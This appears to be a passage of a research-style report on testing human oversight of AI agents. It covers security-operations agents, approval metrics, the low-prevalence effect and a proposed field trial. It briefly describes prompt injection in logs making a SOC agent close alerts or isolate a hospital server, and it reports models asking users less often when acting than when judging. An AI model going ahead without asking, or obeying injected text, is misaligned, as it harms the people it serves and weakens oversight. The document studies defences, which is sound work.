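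### Do analysts lose their skills?

Analysts who see only the exceptions may lose the practice that taught them what normal activity looks like. Bainbridge also warned that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies the warning to security work and adds that automation removes the junior tasks that newcomers learn from. One person interviewed by Thurner and colleagues expected a generation of analysts who could not work without language models. These are predictions, and neither work measured analysts' skills before and after an agent was introduced.

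One field study suggests why lost skills might be hard to replace. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own systems. The employees judged 83 per cent of cases correctly but could almost never correctly explain why. Some of the right answers may have been guesses. If the rest came from experience the employees could not put into words, a manual would not teach it to someone who had never sorted alarms.

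Some evidence suggests that working with a language model can build skills. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 people looked for either phishing emails or network intrusions. They did better with a language model's help, and some of what they had learned carried over when they then worked alone. This is encouraging for training newcomers, but it does not show what happens to an expert who stops practising for years. According to the *AI cybersecurity study* from CSIRO, the Australian research agency, CSIRO plans to extend the eSentire study to two years of data, which might show whether analysts ask for more verdicts over time.

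In Banstola and colleagues' study, one analyst said that the agent, which the researchers called the Companion, left more time to go into depth. The analyst later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". The researchers had offered it only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months. A SOC could likewise withhold the agent from newcomers, and also have everyone sort some ordinary alerts by hand.

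### How this differs from supervising a coding agent

A developer knows what they asked a coding agent to do, even if the request was vague, but an analyst has to work out what somebody else was doing, and the answer is often in another department. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. A SOC can connect its agent to the backup schedule and the calendar of planned changes, so nobody has to supply those facts during an incident. Wang and colleagues' argument that only the user can supply the user's intent is therefore weaker in a SOC.

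The analyst may also lack the authority to act. At one SOC that monitors other companies' networks, an analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could notify customers but could not shut down their connections. An agent at such a SOC should isolate a customer's server only if the customer has agreed in advance which machines the agent may isolate and when.

Attackers have more influence over what a SOC agent reads than over what a coding agent reads, because a SOC agent routinely reads emails, file names and log entries that attackers may have written. Many of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed raised prompt injection and similar attacks without being asked. Hidden text could cause an agent to close the alert about the attack itself. An attacker could also fake the signs of ransomware to make the agent take a hospital's server offline. A SOC can limit that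 damage with fixed rules outside the model, such as a list of servers the agent may never isolate and a maximum number of machines it may isolate in an hour.

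## How to test whether human oversight works

Fixed rules, such as a list of servers an agent may never isolate, are easy to test because a program either blocks a forbidden action or doesn't. Testing people is harder. An organisation needs to know whether they notice danger, whether the whole system of people, automatic reviewers and limits prevents harm, and how much time and work the system takes.

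### What to measure

| Question | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person notice danger? | Catch rate | Dangerous requests refused, divided by dangerous requests shown |
| | False alarm rate | Harmless requests refused, divided by harmless requests shown |
| Does the whole system prevent harm? | Harm that gets through | Harmful actions that ran per 1,000 tasks, grouped by severity |
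| What does it cost? | Requests per task | Approval requests, divided by tasks attempted |
| | Decision time | Seconds between a request and its answer |
| | Tasks completed | Share of tasks finished as the user wanted |

The share of dangerous requests that users refuse, their catch rate, can be a poor guide to the safety of the whole system. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions. At one company, broad allow rules let 70 of them run without asking the user, and users refuse 27 of the other 30. Their catch rate is 90 per cent, but 73 of the actions run. At another company, a sandbox stops 80, and users refuse 3 of the other 20. Their catch rate is 15 per cent, but 17 of the actions run.

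People can block more overreach by refusing more of everything, so Yan also counted how many of the wanted actions went ahead. With automatic review, 96.9 per cent did, compared with 94.1 per cent when people had to approve each action.

Tests of oversight need to measure speed and accuracy separately. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

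### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous actions | Catch rate, because the researcher knows which requests are dangerous | People may behave differently in a test |
| Records of ordinary use | Approvals, interruptions and decision times in real work | Nobody knows which approvals were mistakes |
| Regrading of real sessions | Harm that occurred in real work | Graders make mistakes, and users of different safeguards may do different work |
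| Surveys and interviews | Reasons and habits that logs do not record | People may misjudge or misreport how careful they are |
| Simulated reviewers | What would follow from stated assumptions | No direct evidence about people |
| Benchmarks of when to ask | Whether an agent asks at the right moments | No evidence about how people answer |

Records of ordinary use can be hard to interpret even when they cover many decisions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of requests, and in August the figure was 97 per cent. Users may have become less careful, or the requests may have become safer.

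Researchers can't always be sure who answered an online survey. Wu and colleagues received 583 responses to their survey of developers and kept 203. They removed 251 because respondents finished the 20- to 30-minute survey in less than 13 minutes, and 5 because respondents identified themselves as bots or language models.

People can also answer honestly and still be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any visible sign. It combined the task results with activity logs, eye tracking and participants' own reports. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects, and some misread evidence that pointed to them.

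Simulated reviewers are cheap and easy to control. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one model checked financial summaries that another had written. The experimenter could set how often the summaries contained an error and count every figure the reviewer looked up. The paper acknowledges that its results are not direct evidence about people.

Benchmarks of when to ask test the agent's side of oversight. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and made three to five necessary details in each one missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent can ask a simulated person, which supplies a detail only if the question targets it. If *P* is the share of questions that are relevant and *R* the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, the score is

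$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a precision (*P*) of 8 per cent and a recall (*R*) of 80 per cent, so its score is about 15 per cent. The score gives needless questions and missed ones the same weight, which would be a poor choice for an agent that can delete shared data. Claude Opus 4.6, now an old model, completed 90.7 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3 per cent when it had to work out what to ask.

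An agent's opinion about when to ask the user may not match its behaviour. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 situations in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed action, and in the other it carried out the task with simulated tools. Every model chose to ask less often when carrying out the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks. The two forms differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

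### How a test can change the result

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become less ready to report a target when targets are rare, which lowers both their catch rate and their false alarm rate.

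In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1 per cent. A test with as high a share of overreach as Yan's probably overstates how much people would catch in ordinary work, although the size of the effect may differ between reading commands and searching images.

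Planting more dangerous actions gives researchers more data but also makes those actions less rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that data labelers' sense of how common an event is can change while its real frequency stays the same. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. A researcher who wants to measure ordinary attention should therefore plant dangerous actions rarely and give no feedback until the study ends.

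People are probably more careful when they know they are being tested, especially after they have spotted one planted command, so their response to the first one is the best guide to their ordinary behaviour. A personal stake should also make them more careful, but perhaps not enough to offset the rarity of danger. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets carried the same reward, but rarity affected their performance more than reward did.

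### Who decides which actions are dangerous

A catch rate depends on someone's judgement of which actions were dangerous. To see how much such judgements vary, Turan had a language model play three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Each labelled the same 125 actions as safe, needing approval or to be blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. The statistic is

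$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here *P<sub>o</sub>* is the average share of pairs of reviewers who agree about an action, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the reviewers use each label. Kappa is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree at the level expected by chance. If the three labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that pairs agreed 68 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

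Most of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. The majority label matched Turan's label for 74 per cent of the actions.

Correcting for chance matters most when danger is rare. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), two graders both pass 85 of 100 items and both fail 5, and each fails 5 items that the other passes. They agree on 90 per cent of items, but two graders who each passed 90 per cent at random would agree on 82 per cent, so kappa is only 0.44. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports a real case in which 90 of 100 items belonged to one class. A model's labels matched a person's 77 per cent of the time, but kappa was 0.14.

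Human labellers are still necessary, because the disagreement between Turan's simulated reviewers depends on the characters Turan gave them. Three bolder characters, or three more similar ones, would have produced a different kappa. Pochampally had three computer-science students label 156 situations, and all three agreed on only 79. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was 0.54 for whether the agent should act without asking. People agree much more about facts. When Yan had three people label what kinds of action various tools could take, alpha was 0.88.

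Models can take over part of the labelling once people have checked them on similar cases. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that models agreed with people about whether a text was unsafe roughly as well as people agreed with one another. But human labellers can discover that a question has no single right answer. *AURA-Eval* (2026) dropped 8 of its 251 items after human labelling, four because the scenario contained no clear request from the user and four because more than one label was defensible.

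In the branch case, the user should judge what the instruction meant, and the colleagues who created the branches should judge whether the deletion harmed them. Adding more outside labellers would not supply that knowledge or correct an error the labellers share, such as a tendency to overlook rare dangers.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Chen and colleagues tested how well models decide whether to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. Two general-purpose models had almost the same accuracy but made very different mistakes.

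| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions overall | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 8.3% | 16.5% |
| Went ahead when it should have asked | 27.5% | 16.4% |
| Refused what it should have refused | 52.0% | 81.9% |

A user who wanted few interruptions might prefer GPT-5.5, while a hospital would probably prefer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A rule can also score well while ignoring what matters. After seeing the DelegationBench situations, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for certain words. It matched the human labels 69.1 per cent of the time, better than eight of the ten models. Pochampally then tested 48 pairs of situations that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action. The rule's decision changed in only 9 pairs (19 per cent), while the models responded to the change in 46 to 71 per cent of pairs.

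A curve shows more than a single score. If a program runs actions with a risk score *s* below a threshold *θ* and sends the rest to a person, researchers can calculate for each threshold

$$\text{coverage}(\theta)=\frac{N(s<\theta)}{N}\qquad\qquad\text{risk}(\theta)=\frac{N(s<\theta\text{ and dangerous})}{N(s<\theta)}$$

Coverage is the share of actions that the program runs without asking a human, and risk is the share of those actions that are dangerous. Raising the threshold for asking reduces the number of requests but usually increases risk. An organisation can decide how much risk it will accept, then find the share of actions it can automate.

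The area under this curve is a common summary, with lower values better, but it can also mislead. In Turan's test it was about 0.37, close to the roughly 0.30 that a perfect scorer would get with that mix of actions and far from the roughly 0.66 that random scores would get. But some dangerous actions scored so low that, to catch them all, the program would have had to send nearly every harmless action to the reviewer as well.

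Systems with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

### When most blocks are mistakes

Even a low false alarm rate produces many mistakes when danger is rare. Let *b* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of blocks that are correct is

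$$\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}$$

With auto mode's rates from March 2026 (83 per cent and 0.4 per cent), the answer depends almost entirely on how common danger is:

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17%, or about one in six |
| 1 in 100 | 68% |
| 7 in 18, as in Yan's study | 99% |

A test in which dangerous actions are as common as in Yan's would therefore make nearly every block look correct, even if most blocks in ordinary use were mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, catching every dangerous action would raise the share of correct blocks only from 17 to 20 per cent. Halving the false alarm rate instead would raise it to 29 per cent.

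The false alarm rate may be slightly too high. It counts all of the roughly 40 blocks in a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions as false alarms, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked them, so some may have been correct. If one in 1,000 actions was dangerous, the sample contained about ten dangerous actions, and the reviewer would have blocked about eight of them.

### How certain the published figures are

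Auto mode's 17 per cent miss rate on real overreach corresponds to about nine misses in 52 actions. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates it as

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With nine misses in 52 cases, the interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic would need roughly 220 cases to narrow it to about five percentage points either side.

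The 13.6 per cent catch rate among Anthropic's 1,053 testers is much more precise, with an interval of about 12 to 16 per cent. But the interval accounts only for chance variation, not for any difference between paid testers and developers working on their own projects.

Anthropic also reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the highest success rate *p* compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence would satisfy

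$$(1-p)^{720}=0.05$$

so *p* would be about 0.4 per cent. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios that Trajectory Labs ran ten times each. If a scenario that fails once nearly always fails again, the test provides little more information than 72 attempts would, and the limit rises to about 4 per cent.

The true limit probably lies between these figures. If *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the effective number of attempts is

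$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If *ρ* is 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the limit is 2.3 per cent. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether automatic reviewers respect authorisation, acknowledges the same problem by noting that its 160 test inputs come from only 40 scenarios.

These limits don't apply to other kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs' attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the test, so an attacker who adapted them to the newer models might do better.

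Small numbers cause similar trouble when researchers regrade real sessions. In an example from Jarmak, 20 of 1,000 items contain a defect, so a random sample of 100 would include about two. A grader that missed one of the two would appear to catch only half of all defects. Sampling more of the rare items, then weighting each group by its actual share of all items, works better.

### A study in people's own projects

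In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues wrote that no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents as they arise. Nobody appears to have published a trial that plants dangerous requests in professionals' own projects and randomly assigns safeguards.

Such a trial could last six weeks and compare human approval of every action, automatic review alone, and automatic review that sends people detailed approval requests in doubtful cases. The participants would be developers who already use a coding agent. They would agree in advance that some requests might be tests, without knowing when. About once a week, the program that runs the agent would replace one proposed action with a dangerous one that fits the task, such as deleting a colleague's branches during a clean-up. The program would never run the planted action, even if the developer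 approved it.

If the system has an automatic reviewer, it would judge each planted action first. Researchers could then measure how many planted actions the whole system stopped and, of those that reached a person, how many the person caught. To measure false alarms, the program would also plant a harmless version of each action that differed in one fact, such as who created the branches.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in people's catch rate from 14 to 24 per cent, each group would need about 240 dangerous requests that reach a person, if every answer were independent. But answers from the same person tend to be alike. With six requests per person and a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.3 between each person's answers, each group would need about 600 requests, and so 100 people. Groups with an automatic reviewer would need more, because fewer planted actions would reach a person.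 A few extra people in each group should receive no planted actions, so that researchers could check whether planting them changes how people answer ordinary requests.

Real harm would be harder to compare. Suppose 100 people in one group complete 300 tasks each, and one task in 1,000 ends in serious harm. That group would have about 30 harmful events. If another safeguard halved that number, the trial would have only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If only one task in 10,000 ended in serious harm, the trial would have almost no chance of detecting it. The researchers should therefore also count near misses, such as deletions that someone reversed in time.

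The people who grade harm should not know which safeguard was in use, and they should also grade a random sample of sessions that nobody flagged. The researchers should record requests per task, decision time, tasks completed and any time spent repairing damage. They should publish their planned analysis in advance, as Yan did, and report results for the first planted action separately, because participants can't yet have learned from an earlier one. Since the projects are real, someone outside the research team should monitor harm during the trial and stop the use of any safeguard that is clearly doing worse than the others.
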